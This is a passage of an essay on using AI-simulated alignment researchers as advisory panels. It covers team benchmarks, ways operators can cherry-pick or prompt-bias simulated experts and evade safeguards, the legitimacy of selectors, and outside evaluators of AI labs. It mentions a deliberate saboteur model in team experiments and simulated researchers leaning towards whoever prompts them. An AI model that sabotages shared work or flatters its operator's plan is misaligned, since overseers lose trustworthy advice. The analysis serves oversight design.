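| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 83 | 87 | 86 | 86 |
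| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 73 | 80 | 76 | 83 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 44 | 48 | 51 | 60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 14 | 26 | 28 | 36 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 61 | 70 | 63 | 75 |

The shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1% that Pappu and colleagues emphasise is measured against an imaginary team that gets a question right whenever at least one member does, which is a very demanding standard. On four of the five benchmarks, teams that discussed the questions without a hint scored within about two percentage points of their best member. With only 100 questions per benchmark, such small differences could be due to chance. Nobody had to identify the best member first, so this result is what a selector who can't rank researchers would want. On the fifth benchmark, MATH-500, the team scored more than ten points below its best member.

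Teams of models that were told which member had the most expertise on each question beat the best single model on four benchmarks. But an operator would rarely know who has the most expertise on a given alignment question.

Voting without discussion did worst on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5 was right 29% of the time and the other three models on its team between 12% and 15%, so the weaker models often outvoted it. A panel of alignment researchers with equal votes could fail in the same way if one of them is much better than the others.

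These experiments don't show how simulated alignment researchers would behave. The survival teams used two small and now dated models, and the benchmark teams used different models rather than one model playing several people. Most importantly, the questions had answers that a knowledgeable member could show to be right. A simulated Soares arguing about the dangers of a future system couldn't show that he was right, and the others might well compromise with him out of habit. The same habit was useful when Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the survival tasks, since the team's results hardly suffered. But a team that ignores a saboteur may also ignore the only member who has noticed a real danger.

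An operator can keep most of the benefit of a debate by recording each simulated researcher's estimate before and after it. If the estimates converge, she can look for the argument that changed the researchers' minds. If there isn't one, she can discard the compromise and average the original estimates.

### Separate projects in parallel

When researchers recommend incompatible plans, the operator can give each simulated researcher a separate project. A copy of Leike could build tools for checking AI research while a copy of Hubinger looks for failures that appear only in more capable models. Neither has to compromise, and an unusual idea can be fully tested even if most of the researchers would vote against it.

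If each of four projects has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Shared assumptions lower that chance. Suppose all four rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has an independent 40% chance of success if it is. Each project still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 44%. An operator running several projects should therefore look for plans that would fail for different reasons.

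The operator also has to recognise a success. If she can't tell which of the four projects worked and picks one at random, her chance of picking a successful one is 20%, the same as if she had run one project. Chen and colleagues' agents could work in parallel on each alignment failure because benchmarks showed which method was best. For conceptual work, she may end up with four finished research programmes and experts who still disagree about which is any good.

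Simulated researchers are easy to copy, but their experiments may still be expensive. Four projects that each need to train a large model could cost four times as much as one, and splitting a fixed budget might leave every project too small to be informative. The operator could start with short pilots and then concentrate the budget on the most promising. This would favour plans that show results early, so she might reserve some of the budget for researchers who said at the start that their plans would take longer.

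Parallel projects also offer little protection when one of them could endanger everyone. If Soares is right that training an AI to do alignment research makes it dangerous, running his preferred project alongside that training won't make the training safe. A panel can give the operator a range of estimates of the danger, but she still has to decide how much risk to accept and whether to allow the training at all.

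## How could an operator pick researchers to get the answer it wants?

Suppose an AI company wants to train a model to do alignment research and to announce that a panel of simulated experts has approved the plan. Real researchers disagree about such plans, so the company can probably assemble a panel that approves, and its critics could just as easily assemble one that rejects the plan. Choosing researchers or simulation runs for their conclusions is cherry-picking, and an operator can do it at every stage from deciding who is an expert to publishing the result.

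### From the definition of an expert to the published result

The company first has to decide who counts as an alignment researcher. If it considers only people who have trained large models, many of its candidates will work for companies that build them. If it considers anyone who has published on the risks of AI, the list will include philosophers and campaigners who want the training stopped. The company could defend either definition without mentioning its plan.

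Lawyers keep a similar freedom even under a scheme meant to stop them from choosing friendly witnesses. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* describes a service in which a neutral intermediary finds the expert, but the lawyer still specifies the expert's specialty and education.

Researchers who refuse to take part also change the list. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists on whether they would evaluate defendants who might face the death penalty. The 42 who would refuse all such work opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than the 140 who would work for either side or the court. The experts available in these cases may therefore support the death penalty more than their profession does. Similarly, researchers who consider a simulation project dangerous may be the most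 likely to decline to be simulated. If the operator simulates only those who consent, the panel would then be friendlier to the project than the field is, even though the operator hadn't turned anyone away.

The operator next chooses who goes on the panel. Christopher Robertson writes in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* that a lawyer rarely needs to try several experts, because their past cases and publications show what they are likely to say. He cites a study of doctors who often testified about birth injuries, only 21% of whom split their cases almost evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. Well-known alignment researchers are at least as predictable on the questions they write about. An operator can guess what Soares would say about training an AI to do alignment research, so it can leave him off the panel before running any simulations.

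An operator who has settled on the names can still put beliefs into the prompt, as the recipe for a pocket MIRI does by specifying whom its "top expert" should agree with. Merely stating a belief can change the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received an instruction to analyse the data rigorously and a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer. It then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. On all four questions, agents given opposite beliefs tended to report different, often opposite, results.

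Most of these reports looked sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed each of 40 analyses, and 78% of the analyses got a pass from at least two of the three. The agents still disagreed, though by less, when the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. Alignment questions often have no data to limit what an agent can conclude, so a paragraph describing an agent's beliefs could matter more there, but the experiment didn't test this.

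An operator could also keep the same panel and change the answer by changing the simulation's technical settings. Researchers sometimes use language models to produce "silicon samples", which are simulated answers to surveys of people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeated part of a well-known study of this kind with different settings, and the correlation between the patterns in the simulated and human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

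Finally, the operator can rerun the simulation until it gives the desired answer, and can leave some runs out of the report. The agents that Miao and colleagues studied did something like both. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they used earlier ones to decide what to try next. When they chose a model to report, they tended to pick one that fit their belief better than the average model from the last round did. Someone who read only the final report would not see the other 99 models.

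### What ten attempts do to the evidence

If each of ten simulated researchers independently has a 20% chance of endorsing a plan, the chance that at least one endorses it is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The operator can then truthfully announce that a simulation of a respected researcher supports the plan. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, calls the courtroom version of this practice "expert mining". In his example, a defendant wants to show that contaminated soil is clean, and each test misses the contamination 25% of the time. If the defendant orders ten tests, there is a 94% chance that at least one will come back clean.

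How much the endorsement is worth depends on how many times the operator asked. Suppose a simulated researcher would endorse a sound plan 60% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. If the operator asks once and gets an endorsement, the likelihood ratio is 3 in the plan's favour. If the operator asks ten times and reports only that somebody endorsed the plan, the ratio is:

(1 − 0.4¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 1.1

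An endorsement found this way is almost no evidence that the plan is sound, because an unsound plan would usually get one too. But the ten answers together are informative. If two of the researchers endorsed the plan and eight rejected it, the ratio is (0.6 / 0.2)² × (0.4 / 0.8)⁸, or about 0.035, which favours the plan being unsound by about 28 to 1. A reader who sees only one of the endorsements would think the evidence favours the plan being sound.

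These figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers from personas simulated on one model probably aren't. Suppose the shared model leads every persona to reject the same half of all plans, and each persona has a 40% chance of endorsing any other plan. Each persona still endorses 20% of plans overall, but the chance that at least one of ten personas endorses a given plan falls from 89% to about 50%. An operator who wants approval would do better to change the model or the wording than to keep adding personas.

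### Asking again costs almost nothing

Expense limits expert mining in court. Robertson points out that a new expert needs several hours to learn the facts of a case, while the expert and the lawyer each charge hundreds of dollars an hour. Consulting several experts is also somewhat risky, because the other side may find out and tell the jury.

Simulation removes most of this cost. A complete run by one of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so ten would cost less than $17. A simulation that carries out months of research would cost far more, but one that reads a plan and gives an opinion might cost less.

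Real researchers also remember being consulted, so if a company asks ten of them and publishes only the one favorable opinion, the other nine can complain. If it asks ten simulations instead, the real researchers may never learn that their simulated versions objected. A real researcher who has said no may also get annoyed when asked again, but each new run of a simulation starts with no memory of the last one.

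### Operators who mean well

An operator can do this without being dishonest. The person choosing the researchers judges their reasoning partly by her own opinions, so an argument for something she already believes tends to look more careful than an argument against it. If a simulated researcher rejects her plan, she may suspect a badly written prompt, look for a flaw and find one, since most prompts have flaws. She then fixes the prompt and runs the simulation again, though she would have had no reason to look for a flaw if the simulation had approved her plan.

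Her corrections could all be improvements and still bias the result. Suppose the simulation endorses the plan in half of its runs, whatever the prompt. If she accepts the first endorsement but makes a correction and reruns the simulation after each rejection, up to twice, she will get an endorsement 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Checking favourable answers just as hard would reduce the bias, but she would have to do it even when nothing seemed wrong.

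The notes kept by Miao and colleagues' agents include an example of this. Two agents fitted nearly the same simple model and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs reported the pattern as consistent. The agent with pro-immigration beliefs said that differences between countries probably distorted the result, and decided to adjust for them. That objection is reasonable, and many statisticians would raise it, but the agent with anti-immigration beliefs didn't raise it about a result it had expected.

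Knowing about bias may not help much. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators think they are less prone to bias than their colleagues, and suggest willpower and introspection as remedies. An operator who relied on her own sense of fairness would be using the same judgement that made the argument she liked look better.

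### Two disputed panels of real researchers

In two surveys from 2026, readers objected to the choice of real researchers. CaML polled a panel of 14 and a wider online community on whether, at the margin, work on s-risks from AI (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on x-risks (existential risks, such as human extinction). On a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement), the panel averaged +1.2 and the community −1.2, the largest gap between the two groups on any question.

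When CaML invited the community to vote, it described the panel as "alignment researchers". But the reader who had counted about five specialists in animal welfare or digital minds among the 14 also counted one who focused on astronomical suffering and at least one more who was unusually concerned with suffering, for a total of about half the panel. The reader doubted that anyone would say close to half of the field's core researchers work on these subjects, and thought CaML should have put its warning about the panel before the end of the post. CaML accepted the criticism as fair and offered to make the point at the top. It also said that people who had thought deeply about the area were helpful for anchoring the poll.

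This is a good reason to consult specialists about s-risks, but a weak one for treating their average as the view of alignment researchers. A panel's average can depend heavily on how many specialists it includes. In an invented example, if seven specialists average +3 and seven other researchers average −0.6, the panel averages +1.2. With one specialist and 13 others at those same averages, it would average about −0.3. The community that averaged −1.2 wasn't a random sample, because everyone in it had chosen to answer a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum. The panel's composition mattered less on whether s-risk research was on track, since both groups leaned towards saying it wasn't.

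CaML wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, so it has a stake in the answers to these questions. But it published the panellists' names, which let a reader count how many worked in each specialism. An operator who reported only that "14 simulated alignment researchers" had leaned towards s-risk work would have escaped the criticism.

The other dispute concerned the February 2026 survey of people at the Summit on Existential Security, most of whom favoured more work on the danger of humans using AI to seize power. One commenter argued that the organisers had invited people who shared the outlook of a cluster he identified by two of its workplaces, Constellation and Trajan House. He guessed that this cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, recommended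 memos in which central members of the cluster promoted work on AI-enabled takeovers, polled the attendees, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field think.

The organiser who replied said it was fair to call the group selected, because the event was about existential risk. But the organiser thought the commenter had overstated the memos' influence. The organisers had recommended some memos at the start, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The organiser's main impression was that the leaders held a wide range of views.

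Another commenter thought this answer missed the point, because several groups that care about existential risk lie outside the cluster. He listed people around MIRI, people around the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning researchers, people who study safety as a problem of many interacting agents and institutions, and people around Anthropic. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the few people in each group who most strongly criticise the consensus. He expected the summit to get a middling score, though he didn't know the full guest list.

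His test suits a simulated panel well. An operator could include one researcher from each of the five groups and still get a friendly panel by choosing those closest to its own view. Asking for each group's strongest critic of the consensus makes that harder, though someone still has to decide what the groups and the consensus are.

### Friendly experts and experts who lean

If an expert hired by one side in a lawsuit supports that side, the lawyer may have chosen someone who already agreed, or the expert may have leaned towards the side that was paying. Real cases involve both. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that lawyers look for psychologists and psychiatrists they expect to support them.

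An experiment can separate them by taking the choice away from the lawyers. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others into thinking they were working for the defence. The experts scored each offender's risk on two standard instruments, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

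The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an expert picked at random from the prosecution group would give a higher score than one from the defence group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The experts didn't seem to notice their bias. The researchers later sent them their scores so they could compare themselves with others, but according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they still didn't see the bias in themselves.

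A simulated researcher could be biased in the same way. The training that makes an assistant helpful can also make it too ready to agree with the user, so even a simulated critic such as Soares might judge a plan more favourably if the prompt reveals that the operator wrote it.

Recent experiments suggest that an operator's chance of getting the answer it wants depends on how strongly its prompt encourages that answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent received a dataset and a hypothesis, such as that soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The prompt was neutral, described the hypothesis as implausible or plausible, asked for analyses that would support it, or openly encouraged the agent to search for a supportive result. The share of analyses supporting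 the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

Most of that increase came from asking for support. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference, and Bertran and colleagues expect the same when a user describes a hypothesis to an AI assistant. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs whose prompts asked for support, compared with less than a quarter of the others. Removing the rejected runs reduced the effect of the prompts but didn't eliminate it.

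Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief produced large differences even without a request for a particular result. This may be because their agents worked for ten rounds, since beliefs made almost no difference in the first. If so, a hint about what the operator wants may have little effect on a simulated researcher who answers a single question, but more on one who spends weeks on a project. But the two experiments also used different models and instructions, so this explanation is uncertain. Models may also differ a great deal in how easily they are influenced, as they did in Tang and Lin's experiment.

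An operator can test whether a simulated researcher favors it by submitting the same plan twice, once as its own and once as a rival's, as in the name-swapping test for deference to famous researchers. This doesn't detect whether the operator picked a researcher who already supported the plan, because that researcher would approve it both times.

In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) proposes a remedy for both problems in court. An intermediary chooses a qualified expert, for example by drawing a name at random from a list, and the expert gives an opinion without knowing which side asked for it. The litigant can keep an unfavourable opinion secret and hire an ordinary expert instead, but to use a favourable one, it must disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on the question. Robertson reports that mock jurors find blinded experts more credible, which gives honest litigants a reason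 to use them.

Gelbach thinks disclosure would make expert mining less attractive but wouldn't end it, because two conflicting opinions don't always cancel out. Suppose a soil test wrongly finds contamination in 5% of clean samples and misses it in 20% of contaminated ones. If one test finds contamination and another doesn't, someone who started with even odds should be 77% confident the soil is contaminated. A plaintiff whose first test came out clean might therefore pay for a second, even knowing the jury would see both. Similarly, an operator might accept publishing one pessimist's rejection if a second pessimist's approval would impress readers more.

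Blinding would be easier to arrange for simulations than for people. An independent organisation could hold the list of researchers, draw the names, write the prompts without mentioning the operator, and count the runs. But the operator could still ignore an unwelcome result and run its own panel. Robertson accepts this loophole because litigants would otherwise have little reason to try blinding. The loophole does little harm if readers know to distrust an unblinded panel, but readers of a company's announcement may not know to do so.

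### Safeguards and ways around them

The simplest safeguard is for the operator to name the panel before seeing any output. The announcement should also fix the model, the prompts, the wording of the question and the number of runs, because changing any of these could change the answer. This stops the operator from replacing a researcher whose simulation gives an unwanted answer. The operator could still choose researchers whose published views favour the answer it wants, or run private trials before announcing the panel. Fixing part of the method in advance can also leave many other choices open. When Miao and colleagues told all their agents exactly which quantity to estimate, agents with opposite beliefs still reached different results.

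Publishing every run deals with the ten attempts directly, since readers can count the rejections. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts too, as they would code and data. These rules would be hard to enforce. Gelbach notes that a litigant who conceals its earlier experts might not get caught, and relies on professional norms and severe penalties for those who are caught. An operator could also leave early runs out of the record by calling them software tests. A log kept by an outside intermediary or by the company that hosts the model would be harder to edit, though an operator that hosts its own model would keep the host's log itself.

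A complete record can also be too long for anyone to read, so readers would need a way to tell whether the featured result is typical. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic called the m-value. An operator would first collect results from many reasonable versions of the simulation, and then calculate:

m = 2 × the share of results at least as far out as the reported one, in the same direction

Suppose an operator announces that its panel gives a plan an 85% chance of success. If only three of 200 reasonable versions gave 85% or more, the m-value is 2 × 3 / 200, or 0.03. A value that small suggests somebody picked the result, or at least that most other reasonable choices would have given a lower one. Miao and colleagues applied the measure to human teams' analyses of immigration and welfare. About 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the analyses were typical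 of what the agents produced.

The m-value depends on who decides which versions are reasonable, so an operator could make a biased result look typical by comparing it with other biased ones. It also measures only how unusual a result is, so a faithful simulation of Soares would look extreme among a hundred optimists even though he might be right. Summaries of the runs can also miss important choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analytical choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents didn't fit the categories prepared for them, and that one such choice changed a conclusion.

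Another safeguard is to let critics name their own representatives. A company that opposes Soares's view might otherwise choose a weak advocate for it, or write a prompt that makes Soares sound unreasonable. MIRI could pick someone it trusts and approve the prompt. But critics can also choose a researcher for the conclusion they expect, and a panel with one member from each side makes a small minority look like half the field. Robertson makes the same complaint about trials, where the jury hears one expert for each side regardless of how the profession is divided. The company would also still decide which critics to invite. If it invited only MIRI, it would leave out four of the five groups on the commenter's list.

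The operator can also repeat the question with a different panel. This works well when the first endorsement came by chance. If the operator got its endorsement by asking ten simulated researchers who each had a 20% chance of approving the plan, a new researcher with the same chance would reject it four times out of five. Repeating the question works badly against handpicking if the same people choose both panels, since a second group of sympathetic researchers will agree with the first. If the operator can keep trying new panels and publish only the one that agrees, repetition becomes another way of cherry-picking.

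Someone who would be content with the opposite answer should therefore choose the second panel before the first panel reports, and both results should appear together. The second panel should also run on another developer's model, which might reveal a bias that comes from one developer's training. Changing models won't correct a slanted prompt, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between opposing beliefs when they switched from Claude to GPT-5.4. Bertran and colleagues also warn that models can inherit shared blind spots from their training data, so two panels chosen by opponents could both approve a flawed plan because neither model had learned to recognise the flaw.

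## Who has the right to make the selection?

People whose safety depends on which researchers are simulated could accept that a laboratory is unusually good at picking them and still ask why it gets to pick. Their question is about legitimacy, meaning a selector's right to make the choice, which is different from skill at making it.

### Knowing best and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He thinks people often confuse expertise with authority, and calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy. It makes sense to defer to a doctor who knows medicine, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

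Estlund asks readers to imagine that one religion is true, including its political implications. If knowing best were enough to justify authority, its followers could rule over everyone who mistakenly doubted it. He thinks the justification for authority must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, including many that are wrong. He doesn't require everyone's agreement, because that would let crazy or vicious people block anything. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this to economists. Reasonable citizens could suspect that economists share an unnoticed bias, and that is enough to defeat a claim to rule based on expertise, even if the suspicion is false.

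Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. But Estlund doesn't rely on numbers or on fairness alone. Tossing a coin is perfectly fair, but hardly anyone would accept it in place of an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer.

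By this standard, a procedure for choosing simulated researchers should do better than chance and be acceptable to reasonable people on both sides of the dispute. A laboratory's private choice might do better than chance, but reasonable people on both sides probably wouldn't accept it. They might accept drawing names at random, but that would do no better than chance.

### High stakes and short deadlines

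Many philosophers would give up a fair procedure to avoid a terrible outcome. Richard Arneson's *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* argues that democracy is legitimate only when it produces better consequences over time than the feasible alternatives. Halstead's *High Stakes Instrumentalism* (2016) finds that almost all democratic theorists accept a weaker principle: if democratic procedures would produce a severe injustice and a feasible undemocratic procedure would not, we ought to use the undemocratic one. Many countries let unelected judges overrule majorities for this kind of reason.

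A laboratory could argue that it should let its own experts choose the advisers, because misaligned AI might kill everyone and a public process would take months. This argument works only if the experts' choice would avert the disaster. Halstead doesn't try to prove the equivalent claim about governments, and says he is unsure whether it is true. Such a claim is even harder to establish for alignment, where researchers disagree about who the good judges are. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter argues that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise isn't available. Halstead's principle can also favour a wider process, if that process would prevent the laboratory's mistake.

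Whether there is time for a wider process depends on how much risk the delay adds. Suppose a laboratory can choose a panel in a day and has a 60% chance of choosing a good one, while a public commission needs three months and has a 75% chance. A good panel leaves a 4% risk of disaster and a bad one leaves 10%. The overall risks are:

laboratory: 0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 10% = 6.4%

commission: 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 10% = 5.5%

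With these invented numbers, the commission is the safer choice unless waiting three months adds more than 0.9 percentage points of risk. Waiting could easily add that much if a reckless competitor were about to release something dangerous. But if the only deadline is the laboratory's own launch date, the laboratory can't reasonably skip a fair procedure, because it can postpone the launch.

### When advice becomes a decision

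Most uses of a simulated researcher don't need public consent. An operator who asks a simulated Hubinger to find a bug in a training script could ask a human consultant to do the same, and the answer doesn't affect outsiders. The public has a stronger claim to a say in the selection when the answer affects the dangers other people face, for example if it determines whether a company releases a model or trains a more capable one.

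Estlund's theory is about states, which give orders and enforce them. A company that releases a model doesn't order anyone to do anything, so his argument doesn't apply directly. His example of the doctor may be more useful. A patient has the right to refuse an operation largely because the patient bears the risk, and everybody would bear some of the risk of a badly misaligned AI.

American law distinguishes advice from decisions by whether the conclusions are binding. In a February 2026 order in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy*, Judge Brian Murphy quoted a Supreme Court opinion saying that a panel that makes recommendations on preventive healthcare "ceased to be an advisory committee" in 2010, when Congress empowered it to issue binding recommendations. A company would give its simulated panel similar power if it adopted a rule that it will release any model the panel approves.

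A panel can also gain this power without a rule granting it. Copies that work without review have it from the start. If a board is supposed to review a panel's recommendations and has accepted all 40, the panel may be giving excellent advice, or the board may have stopped reading it. An operator could find out by inserting a few deliberately bad recommendations and seeing whether anyone objects.

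### Five possible selectors

A selector for these more consequential uses should be competent, independent of the people who want a particular answer, accountable for mistakes, and fast enough to be useful. None of the obvious candidates has all four qualities.

| Selector | Competence | Independence | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Knows its own model best | Low | Mainly to owners and customers | Hours or days |
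| Alignment researchers | High, but they disagree | Mixed, since many work for laboratories | To one another | Weeks |
| An outside evaluator | High at testing models | Depends on who chooses and pays it | To funders and readers of its findings | Days, if it already has access |
| A government | Has to hire or borrow experts | Free of the laboratory, but not of politics | To voters and courts | Months |
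| A citizens' panel | Low at first | High | Weak, since members soon go home | Months |

The laboratory has a good claim to choose the simulated advisers for everyday technical work. It can find out which researchers its model imitates well, and it can give the simulations confidential results. It is also responsible for the model's safety, and companies normally choose their own advisers. These are poor reasons to let it choose a panel that will judge its own plan, because the laboratory profits from approval and its staff may prefer researchers who think the plan is safe.

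If alignment researchers elected the panel themselves, they could draw on what they know of one another's unpublished work, and would probably find the result easier to accept. But someone has to decide who may vote, and the voting rule can matter as much as the voters. Suppose 60 of 100 voters are optimists and 40 are pessimists, and each voter can back five candidates for five seats. If everyone supports their own side, the optimists win all five seats, whereas a proportional system would give them three. Votes also measure esteem, which was a poor guide to accuracy in Burgman and colleagues' workshops. Nominations let a small school of thought put a name forward without winning a majority, but someone else then has to choose among the nominees.

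An outside evaluator working inside the laboratory could run fidelity tests itself and would have much of the laboratory's knowledge. It would also have fewer reasons to want approval, because it doesn't need to sell the model. It is less independent if the laboratory picks it, pays it or can end its access. An evaluator would be a bad auditor of a panel it chose, so different organisations should choose the panel and audit the choice.

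Only a government can force an unwilling laboratory to hand over documents and can apply the same rules to its competitors. Voters can remove the people in charge, and courts can overrule them. But officials may prefer experts who support their policies, and an American panel's conclusions would affect billions of people who can't vote in American elections.

A citizens' panel chosen by lot has no product to sell or research programme to defend. Its members could hear evidence for a few weeks, as jurors do. Choosing by lot also avoids ranking some citizens as wiser than others, which Estlund thinks reasonable people could always object to. But the members would be novices facing conflicting experts, and whoever chose which experts briefed them would have much of the power the lottery was meant to remove.

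A large panel wouldn't necessarily make up for its members' inexperience. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if its members are each more likely to be right than wrong and make independent errors. If 101 citizens are each right 51% of the time about which of two panels is better, their majority is right about 58% of the time, but this falls to about 42% if they are each right 49% of the time. Estlund doubts that we can assume people do better than chance, because a shared prejudice or a bad theory can mislead nearly everyone.

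Citizens are better placed to answer questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable or whether a school of thought with few members deserves a seat. That suggests dividing the work. For high-risk uses, a legislature or citizens' panel could set rules on these questions, researchers could nominate candidates, an independent body could choose among them, and the laboratory could run the simulations. Setting this up would take months but could be done before anyone needs it, and choosing a particular panel of researchers to simulate might then take only days.

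### Rules for real expert bodies

Governments have long had to choose experts for disputed questions, and some of their rules would suit a simulated panel. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It also requires a charter, open meetings and public records. An agency therefore can't lawfully gather a few sympathetic experts in secret and present their report as independent advice.

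A lawsuit over the Department of Energy's five-member Climate Working Group tested these rules. *What a Recent Court Win Reveals About the Trump Administration's Unlawful Attacks on Climate Science*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes all five members as known climate contrarians. The government used their report in proposing to overturn its official finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The Union and the Environmental Defense Fund brought the lawsuit. Their complaint (Environmental Defense Fund et al., 2025) said that the department had hidden the group's existence for months and stacked it with people who held one point of view. In January 2026, a federal judge rejected the government's argument that the group was exempt from the rules (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026).

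The campaigners won, but the case shows how limited the law can be. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the court accepted that the government had corrected the lack of information by disclosing records. The group had already written its report, so it was too late for a balanced committee to write it instead.

"Fairly balanced" is also vague, and some American judges have doubted that courts can enforce it. The law doesn't list the points of view that count or specify whether each should get seats in proportion to its supporters. A selector in climate science can at least compare a committee with a broad consensus, but in alignment, an equal panel of optimists and pessimists might look balanced to one researcher and absurd to another. The Act applies to federal agencies, not private laboratories. Congress wrote it for committees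 of people, so it isn't clear whether it would cover an agency that consulted eight simulations.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, separates nomination from selection. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The bureau of each working group, made up of scientists elected by member governments, selects from the nominees. It has to consider the range of scientific views and expertise, where the authors come from, the balance of men and women, and the mix of newcomers and people who worked on earlier reports. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC chose 721 authors and editors from 2,858 nominees.

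This makes it hard for one government to fill a chapter with its favourites. It doesn't guarantee that the best people are selected, because a researcher has little chance without a nomination from a government or organisation. Critics have also complained that authors from rich countries are overrepresented. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and recommended formal criteria for selecting its lead authors. The process is also slow, since a full assessment takes years.

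A laboratory could separate nomination from selection, as the IPCC does, without following the IPCC's timetable. MIRI, academic departments and the laboratories' own safety teams could each nominate researchers, and a body that none of them controls could choose the panel and publish its reasons. The IPCC also leaves climate policy to governments, although they approve the summaries of its reports line by line. In the same way, a simulated panel could estimate the danger of a plan and leave someone else to decide whether to accept it.

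### Outside scrutiny of laboratories in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. Later that month, leaders of several large AI companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the pledge is voluntary and that the document signalled no government regulation for now.

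Anthropic has gone furthest in doing this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

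Unlike banks, which don't choose their regulators, Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them, and Reuters reports that experts worry about the evaluators' independence as a result. Evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, for instance by not owning its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture's role is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Accenture as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, but Anthropic will pay for its work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

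CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with evaluators in October. The company had recently dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Scrutiny of this kind could cover the choice of simulated researchers, but nothing seems to ensure that it will. If Anthropic used a simulated panel to review a safety plan, METR's staff might come across it, and they can publish findings about the company's practices. But none of the published accounts says that evaluators will check how simulated experts are selected. The accounts concentrate on what models can do, how models misbehave and how companies manage the risks. No laboratory appears to have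 published rules for deciding whom to simulate or when a simulated panel's advice needs outside review.

Evaluators would also need a way to judge such a choice. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, as saying that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings where researchers test a model. An evaluator would have the same trouble with a fidelity test made of short questions. But evaluators would need little evaluation science to check who chose the panel, whom they left out and how many times they ran it.

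### The consent of the people simulated

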